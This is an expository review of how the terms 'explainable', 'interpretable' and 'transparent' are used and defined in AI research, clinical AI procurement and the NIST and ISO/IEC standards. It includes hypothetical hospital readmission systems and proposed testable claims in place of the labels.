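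During practice, one group got no explanations. Another got real ones, for example that someone with a long life ahead should start late because the monthly payments would be higher. The third got empty ones, which said little more than that the best age would bring the most money. In the test, participants were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant. Yet the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

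This supports the view that satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Participants who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who got none, so it does not show that people are pleased by just any explanation. The explanations also taught a pension rule, so the result may not apply to SHAP charts, which describe a model's output.

Earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues summarise also had mixed results. In one, empty explanations of food recommendations raised trust as much as real ones. In another, empty explanations raised trust only if people believed a human had written them. In a third, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps affected users' confidence differently, so some users notice what an explanation contains.

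Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of electricity forecasts in five experiments. Two language models turned SHAP values into prose, and separate runs of the same models took the place of human readers. In the first experiment, these judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also saw the prose, a difference that was not significant. Lukassen and colleagues concluded from a control experiment with empty text that the presence of text, not its content, raised the judges' confidence. In another experiment, the prose made the judges less likely to notice when a forecast was unreliable because its inputs were unlike the training data.

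The experiments had no human participants, so they are weak evidence about people. But Lukassen and colleagues also cite human studies in which explanations harmed decisions. In one 2021 study, people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data. In another from the same year, explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations and did not improve the combined performance of human and AI. These harms are among the clearest documented, but they were caused by the explanations rather than by the word "explainable".

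### The effect of the word alone

To test the label's effect, researchers could show two groups of nurses the same screen from system B, the boosted trees with a SHAP chart, and tell only one group that the system is "explainable". Any difference in trust would then be due to the word. No one seems to have run this kind of experiment on "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent", but a few studies come close.

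Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, asked 478 online participants to read about AI that assists drivers. Two groups read the same stories, except that the AI was called "trustworthy" in one version and "reliable" in the other. The groups differed significantly on only two of 13 outcomes. Participants who read "trustworthy" rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent. If the outcomes were independent, chance would produce two or more such differences about one time in seven. Each group also read a definition of its word, so the experiment did not test the effect of the label alone.

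Graded labels seem to have a larger effect. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels that graded their trustworthiness from low to high. Higher grades increased trust, the intention to use a product and the price people thought it was worth. Participants rated products without a label much like those with a middle grade. These grades were meant to summarise several criteria for trustworthy AI, but authors who call their own model explainable usually don't base the word on such a scale.

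Patients also value a promise of explainability even when they see no explanation. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, had 596 people in Singapore choose repeatedly among three imaginary hospital AI systems. The descriptions varied in six ways, including whether the system's suggestions could be explained as well as a doctor's. Explainability accounted for 27.7% of the weight in people's choices, second to who bore responsibility (31.5%). The quality of the suggestions accounted for about 9%.

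The calculation compares the best and worst options on offer. The worst quality was "as good as a doctor's", while the worst explainability was none at all, so the result does not mean patients would accept bad advice if it came with reasons. The survey also defined explainability for its respondents. Its results suggest that people want what they take "explainable" to mean, so a loose label could mislead them, but the survey did not test whether it does.

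### Warnings about clinical products

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, warn that vendors could "fairwash" clinical products by choosing explanations that are technically accurate but leave out whatever would worry a hospital. They also warn that clinicians may take a correlation for a cause, as a doctor might with the negative bar for age in the Shapley example. Martens and colleagues describe similar risks, such as a lender that blames a refusal on income and hides an explanation that mentions the applicant's sex. They use invented cases and ask researchers to study how common and how serious these risks are. Neither paper documents a case in which such harm occurred.

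Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, come closest to blaming the label when they write that clinicians might place unwarranted confidence in "models that highlight explainability". They add that users of such models seem less able to spot and correct major errors, perhaps because they have too much information to process. Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence of the same problem with simple models whose workings users can see. If so, even system A, the points card, which nobody would dispute is interpretable, could make nurses less alert to a mistake, and more precise labels would not prevent this harm.

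Leaving out explanations may also have drawbacks. Amann and colleagues studied a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. In an earlier study, it had recognised more cases than the dispatchers, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than dispatchers without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts. The system gave no reasons, which may have made them distrust it, but it also raised many false alarms. The trial did not test whether explanations would have helped.

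### Regulators, assessors and purchasers

Health technology assessors advise governments and health services on which products to use or pay for. *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies* (Farah, Murris and colleagues, 2023) reviews seven guidance documents for judging medical AI. All seven address performance and interpretability or explainability in some way, but none offers a method for measuring these properties.

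The documents also use the words differently. In Finland's framework, as Farah and colleagues summarise it, interpretability concerns whether staff can understand the AI's "operational logic", and explainability concerns whether they understand the origin of its decisions. For interpretability, the French agency asks which parameters influence a decision and how the company identified them. A list of important inputs produced by SHAP could therefore support a claim of interpretability in France, but in Finland it would be better evidence of explainability. A company that copied its French answer into a Finnish application would not have addressed whether staff can understand the AI's operational logic.

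Other documents add more meanings. Joint principles from American, Canadian and British regulators include "user interface interpretation" in the information users need. A South Korean guideline lists interpretability under version control, next to training data management.

The meaning of "transparent" varies at least as much in writing for clinicians. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* uses it for both how a tool makes decisions and how people govern the tool, for instance through audits and the choice of data. An expert interviewed in *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* wanted "accuracy transparency", meaning openness about how well algorithms work and where they will fail.

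A supplier could exploit these differences without lying. Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will return within thirty days, and its tender includes this clause: "The system shall be transparent, and clinical staff shall be able to interpret its results." The manager who wrote it wants nurses to be able to tell patients which facts in their records raised their risk score.

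The supplier of system B points to the SHAP chart. The company behind system C, the secret neural network, points to its description of the training patients and the results of its hospital trial as evidence of transparency. To show that staff can interpret the results, it provides a manual, which says that a score of 31% means that about 31 of 100 similar patients will return. Both suppliers can truthfully say that they meet the clause in some sense:

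| What the clause could require | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Staff understand the operational logic (Finland's "interpretability") | Doubtful | No |
| Staff understand where a decision came from (Finland's "explainability") | Perhaps, from the chart | No |
| The supplier names the influential inputs and how it found them (France's "interpretability") | Yes | Not yet, but it could run SHAP |
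| Staff know how to read the display | Yes, with training | Yes |
| The supplier describes its data and tests | Not through the chart | Yes |

If system C is cheaper, the hospital may have no good reason to reject it, and its nurses will get a score they cannot explain. A hospital could also make the opposite mistake. If it used the same clause because it wanted evidence from patients like its own, it might accept system B for its chart and never learn how the supplier had tested it. The clause would have worked if the manager had written down what a nurse should be able to tell a patient. These outcomes follow from the definitions, but they are not evidence that any hospital has bought the wrong system this way.

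### Researchers who compare results

Researchers may think that two papers agree or conflict when the papers describe different properties. Abgrall and colleagues, who complain that people mistakenly interchange the three labels, use "interpretable" for models that are simple by design, such as decision trees. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a clinical review, counts post-hoc methods such as SHAP as one of three forms of interpretability.

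The difference matters because researchers often ask how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable. Suppose one team replaces boosted trees with a points card, and accuracy falls from 82% to 78%. The team reports that interpretability lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Another team keeps its boosted trees, adds SHAP charts and reports that interpretability did not lower accuracy at all. That result was certain in advance, because the charts do not change the predictions. A reviewer who averaged the two results would report a loss of two points, which neither team found.

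Ethical debates can have the same problem. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents opposing arguments. One author asks how patients can trust decisions whose "pathways are unknown and impenetrable". Another replies that clinicians need transparency about the technology but no in-depth explanation of each recommendation, as long as they are satisfied that it is accurate and reliable. The first author is concerned with whether people can follow the model, and the second with evidence that it works. System C could meet the second demand without meeting the first. Defining "explainable" would not settle their disagreement about what trust requires.

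Studies can conflict because of their methods as well as their vocabulary. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%), whereas 86% to 92% of participants in British citizens' juries preferred accuracy in health care. The jurors had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, while the patients weighed several features at once. That difference could explain the conflict even if everyone understood "explainable" the same way.

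### Whether experts can ignore the label

Expert readers may lose little, because they skip the label and go to the methods section. Nauta and colleagues could classify hundreds of papers by reading them, whatever terms the papers used. Any specialist who reads that a team ran SHAP on boosted trees knows what kind of system it is. The experts in the loan-approval study were also better than the novices at judging the systems, although that study tested explanations, not labels.

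The argument works for a specialist in AI methods who reads one paper in full, but it is weaker for experts in other subjects. The people who scored sleep recordings knew their field well but still trusted the AI with explanations more than their own work. A cardiologist may know which features of a heartbeat matter without knowing whether a SHAP chart shows what the model would do if one of those features changed.

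A methods section usually names the tool, but it may not make clear whether the author used "explainable" to claim that users understand the output. Most application papers that use SHAP or LIME contain no test that would let a reader work this out, and even an expert cannot recover a definition if the author never chose one.

People also make many decisions without having read the methods. Literature reviewers decide from search results which papers to open, and a hospital manager comparing bids may never see a paper at all. To measure how much expertise protects readers from loose labels, researchers could give AI specialists, clinicians and purchasers the same paper with and without "explainable" in its abstract. They could ask what the system lets a nurse do and record who turned to the methods section before answering.

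## Attempts to fix the vocabulary

Some researchers and standards bodies want everyone to use the three terms the same way. Others accept that usage will vary, and ask authors to define the terms in each paper or replace them with a claim that readers can test.

### One vocabulary for every discipline

In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022), Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues set out to write definitions that engineers, lawyers and social scientists could share. They invited 18 experts to a public online meeting in April 2021, and the resulting article covers eight fields, including machine learning, law, sociology and labour rights.

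Joyce and colleagues tabulated how sixteen earlier papers used words such as "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent". They then replaced "explainability" with "transparency" and "interpretability" because they considered those two words more consistent. Their own table weakens this reason, because the meanings of both words also vary between papers. Transparency, for example, can mean one person's ability to comprehend a whole model, a description of its equations and assumptions, or a way of preparing its inputs.

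In their introduction, Graziani and colleagues cite Lipton's 2016 article as using "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but a few paragraphs later they list it among those that clearly distinguish the words. Both readings have some basis, because Lipton treated post-hoc explanation as one kind of interpretability but separated it from transparency. The choice affects their finding that more researchers distinguish the words than equate them. They name eight papers that distinguish the words and six that do not, so moving Lipton's to the second group would produce a tie.

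Graziani and colleagues take their own definition from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory in which all its theorems still hold. By analogy, an AI system is interpretable if someone can translate its "working principles and outcomes" into language people understand without affecting the system's validity. But an AI system has no theorems, so it is less clear what the translation must preserve. The definition also allows approximations that maintain validity "as much as possible", without specifying how much error is acceptable.

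They do not apply the definition consistently either. They recommend local methods such as LIME, which explain one prediction at a time, as the better way to achieve interpretability, but their table classifying the methods lists none of the four kinds of local method as contributing to interpretability.

### What the standards bodies say

Standards bodies have more authority than a group of academics. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines all three words. NIST is now revising the framework. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a guide from two international standards organisations, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. In the table,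 the ISO/IEC definition of "explainability" comes from the published guide, and the other two entries come from a March 2025 draft.

| Word | Graziani and colleagues | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The branch of research that generates explanations for complex AI systems | A representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates | A property that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour |
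| Interpretability | People can translate the system's workings and results into understandable language without affecting its validity | The meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose | No entry for the word alone; "intrinsic interpretability" means that a model's structure or content makes its decision process intelligible |
| Transparency | People know the role of the system's components and its overall behaviour, and can simulate them | The extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs | Relevant people receive appropriate information about the system |

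NIST and ISO/IEC agree most closely on transparency, which both define in terms of information. Fuller reports on system C, the secret neural network, could therefore make it more transparent by their definitions, but not by Graziani and colleagues', because nobody could simulate the network.

The two bodies differ more on interpretability. NIST links transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it made a decision and interpretability to "why". It suggests addressing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. The SHAP chart in system B, the boosted trees, is an attempt to do this. Under the ISO/IEC draft, however, system B would be an "opaque box", a model without intrinsic interpretability.

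ISO/IEC's definitions have also changed. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article by the French telecoms company Orange, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defined explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A SHAP chart comes close to doing that. The 2025 definition depends on whether a particular audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour, which is hard to establish without a user evaluation. An author who writes "explainable according to ISO/IEC" therefore needs to say which standard they mean.

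The ISO/IEC draft also allows an explanation to give reasons the system did not use. An explanation can be either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected a decision, or a "justification", which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. If a language model wrote a sound medical argument for each of system C's scores, the argument could count as an explanation even though the network had never used it. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires more, since people have a right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

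Some of the people consulted had wanted a stricter definition. AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records a proposal that an explainable system should "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior"; the 2025 definition does not include the word "correctly". Participants also proposed a separate policy definition, under which an organisation could achieve explainability by giving users documentation or basic training. In the online discussion that followed, one commenter wanted to call a model interpretable only if experts could fairly easily predict its output. Adam Leon Smith, who was helping to develop the standard, promised to pass this on but expected other experts to disagree.

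The drafters found "black box" easier to deal with because they gave each of its meanings a separate term. In the ISO/IEC draft, a "closed box" is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs, and an "opaque box" is one without intrinsic interpretability. System C is both. System B is opaque but not closed if the hospital has its files. A reader who sees "closed" or "opaque" knows whether publishing the model would help.

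### The case against uniformity

A single definition may serve some readers badly because they need different things from a system. Graziani and colleagues illustrate this with a transparent car. An engineer thinks of pistons and how they combine into an engine, while a legislator thinks of what the driver knows about starting, steering and stopping. Both views are correct, but the engineer's account would not make a driver safer. Their article therefore lists field-specific definitions beside the global ones, and its stated aim is "not to impose one taxonomy above another".

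Lawyers cannot adopt an outside definition, because the words are already in legislation. Graziani and colleagues expected the Court of Justice to draw on other branches of science if it had to interpret "transparency" in the AI Act, and saw this as a reason for a unified taxonomy. When the Court later interpreted a disputed phrase in the GDPR, it compared translations of the law. The Court may approach the AI Act differently, but a taxonomy from computer science would be only one of several influences on the judges.

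A broad word is also useful as the name of a field, because a narrow definition would exclude some research that people in the field want to read. ISO/IEC chose "explainability" as an umbrella term so that their guide could help organisations comply with regulatory requirements, whichever label the regulator used. Srinivas follows popular usage in applying "XAI" to both explainability and interpretability.

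Agreement may also come too early. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want guidelines for their field that stay open to revision, so that researchers don't fix their assumptions too soon. Longo and colleagues likewise propose a periodically updated glossary for all disciplines. Updates would keep the glossary useful, but readers of older papers would need to know which edition an author had used.

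These objections count against requiring everyone to use a single meaning. An author who applies the name of a field to a particular model still needs to explain what it means there.

### A fresh definition in each paper

Authors who define the words for themselves, as Lipton recommended, don't need general agreement. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of this approach. It identifies three positions in the literature. Some researchers hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default, some hold that an explainable model is interpretable by default but not the reverse, and some use the words interchangeably.

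Zhong also defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event understandable. The distinction between making sense of information and giving it to someone else is clear. Zhong warns that an explainer can communicate an account without the recipient understanding it.

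The usual objection is that this approach multiplies definitions. The sixteen papers in Graziani and colleagues' table form 120 pairs, and a reader might have to work out for each pair whether both papers use their terms in the same sense. With a shared vocabulary, the reader would need only sixteen comparisons, one between each paper and the standard.

An author may also define a word carefully and still use it in another sense. Zhong calls a computational step "model interpretation" and has to explain that running it is not interpretation in the paper's sense. And a definition in the body of a paper does not help someone who reads only the title or abstract.

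Few researchers seem to define the words formally. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It found a formal definition of explainability or interpretability in about 11% of the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With that many errors, the true share could be well above or below 11%, and 25 checks across twenty questions are too few to judge the model's accuracy on any one question. The question about definitions asked for mathematical ones, so a paper that defined the word clearly in prose might not have been counted.

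### Replacing the label with a claim

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to state the problem they want to solve precisely enough to specify what they are explaining and to whom. They do not try to settle what the words mean. They offer counterfactual explanations as a good example, because researchers in that area have the definite goal of finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. A poor example is a method that extracts "human-understandable concepts" from a model when nobody has said what counts as a concept.

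Their checklist for papers has five questions:

1. Is there a precise definition of the goal, based on who will use the explanation and how?
2. Could an experiment refute the main claim?
3. Have the researchers tested faithfulness in a way that fits the goal?
4. Is there a concrete use, rather than a vague one such as "helps trust"?
5. Have people used the explanation for its intended task?

If a paper cannot meet the last of the five criteria, Moshkovitz and colleagues accept an automated measure, provided researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim set a similar condition for proxy measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept that no single paper may meet all five criteria. Srinivas, a co-author, admits that the group's own papers do not always meet them. He is stricter about the second criterion, however, and advises authors to consider removing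 claims that are hard to refute.

The main argument against this programme is that it may slow useful work. Deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later, and explanation methods might too. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy improve on shared tests, whereas XAI has no comparable sign of progress. This reply is convincing for methods meant to help users, since without a stated goal nobody can tell whether a new chart is better than the old one. It applies less to scientists exploring how networks work, whom Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt from most of their criticism.

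Lan and colleagues take a similar approach to mechanistic interpretability, pairing common mistakes with checks. Researchers who find information inside a network should intervene to test whether the network uses it, and those who show a few convincing examples should also report random cases and failures. The paper opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods had made their results incomparable. A better definition of "mechanism" might not have revealed this problem.

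Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and describe good guidelines as "guides, not doctrines". An author could technically satisfy a checklist by making a claim so modest that it is hardly worth testing. Checklists can also contain the ambiguity they are meant to remove. For example, Joshi and colleagues give conflicting instructions about "encodes".

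### "An explainable model for readmission" in three claims

Suppose the developers of system B write, "We present an explainable model for readmission." The sentence could mean that the chart accurately describes the model, that nurses understand it, or that it improves care. The table gives a testable version of each meaning, using invented thresholds.

| Claim | For whom, and why | Test | Result that would refute it |
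|---|---|---|---|
| For at least 90% of patients, the input with the longest bar is also the one that changes the score most when we replace it with other patients' values | Developers and auditors, to find what drives a score | Take 1,000 records that played no part in training, replace each of the sixty inputs in turn and compare the changes with the bars | The longest bar matches the largest change for fewer than 90% of patients |
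| After half an hour of training, nurses with the chart can tell which of two changes to a record would lower the score more, and do so more often than nurses without it | Ward nurses, to answer patients' questions about the score | Assign nurses at random to see the record and score with the chart, without it or with an uninformative chart, and run the model to get the right answers | Nurses with the real chart do no better than the other two groups |
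| Wards that use the score with the chart have fewer readmissions within thirty days than wards that use the score alone | Hospital managers, to decide whether the chart is worth having | Assign wards at random to one version or the other and count readmissions | The rates are the same, or higher with the chart |

The first claim could easily fail, because a Shapley value averages an input's effect over many combinations of known inputs, whereas the test changes one input and keeps the rest. If the two often disagreed, a nurse who assumed the longest bar marked the most influential single fact would often be wrong. The developers also could not simply substitute fidelity, a standard measure. Graziani and colleagues describe it as the share of cases in which a simpler model agrees with the complex one, but a chart for one patient gives no predictions for other patients.

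The claims also take very different amounts of work to test. A programmer could test the first in a day or so. Testing the second would take perhaps a few dozen nurses if the effect is large. For the third, suppose the chart lowers the share of patients who return from 20% to 18%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

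Showing that one claim is true would not establish the others. For example, the chart might reduce readmissions just by making staff spend longer on each patient, regardless of what the bars showed. None of the three claims would show that changing a highlighted fact would keep a patient out of hospital. That is a causal question, and Longo and colleagues point out that standard post-hoc methods do not settle it.

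Developers who have only run SHAP have no evidence for any of these claims. They can still write, "We predict readmission with boosted trees and report SHAP values for each patient, relative to the average patient." They can support that statement without a user evaluation, although readers would also want the settings that Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers. The developers could keep "explainable AI" as a keyword so people can find the paper.

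### Whether any of this has changed practice

Official adoption is the easiest effect to document. European standards bodies approved ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary without modification, and the national standards organisations of 34 countries have to implement it. This obliges those organisations to recognise the standard, but a cardiologist can still use "explainability" in a different sense.

Researchers' habits seem to have changed less. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that earlier calls for better definitions and evaluation have not led to cumulative progress, and they found user studies in only 11% of the 617 papers they reviewed. Nauta and colleagues found them in 22% of the conference papers they reviewed from 2014 to 2020. The two audits covered different conferences and selected papers differently, so the share may not have fallen, but there is no sign of improvement in the figures.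 In mechanistic interpretability, Lan and colleagues still find no widely enforced standard for checking experiments. They cite encouraging precedents in other fields, such as MIAME, which sets minimum reporting requirements for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

Finding out whether researchers have adopted Graziani and colleagues' taxonomy would require reading the papers that cite it and comparing their usage with its definitions. Citations alone would not be enough, because researchers may cite the taxonomy only to note that definitions vary, then use the words as before. A journal could test a checklist by requiring it for a randomly chosen half of submissions, then asking readers who don't know which papers used it to judge whether each paper's claims match its evidence.

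Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, sixteen because it was popular and ten because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. People who choose tools this way may never read a taxonomy, but they do see the software's documentation and output, so these may also be a place to intervene. PyTorch's developers put their warning about "deconvolution" in the documentation. The developers of an explanation tool could similarly print the comparison group under each chart, with a sentence on what the bars do not show, and authors who copied the chart into a paper might copy the sentence too.
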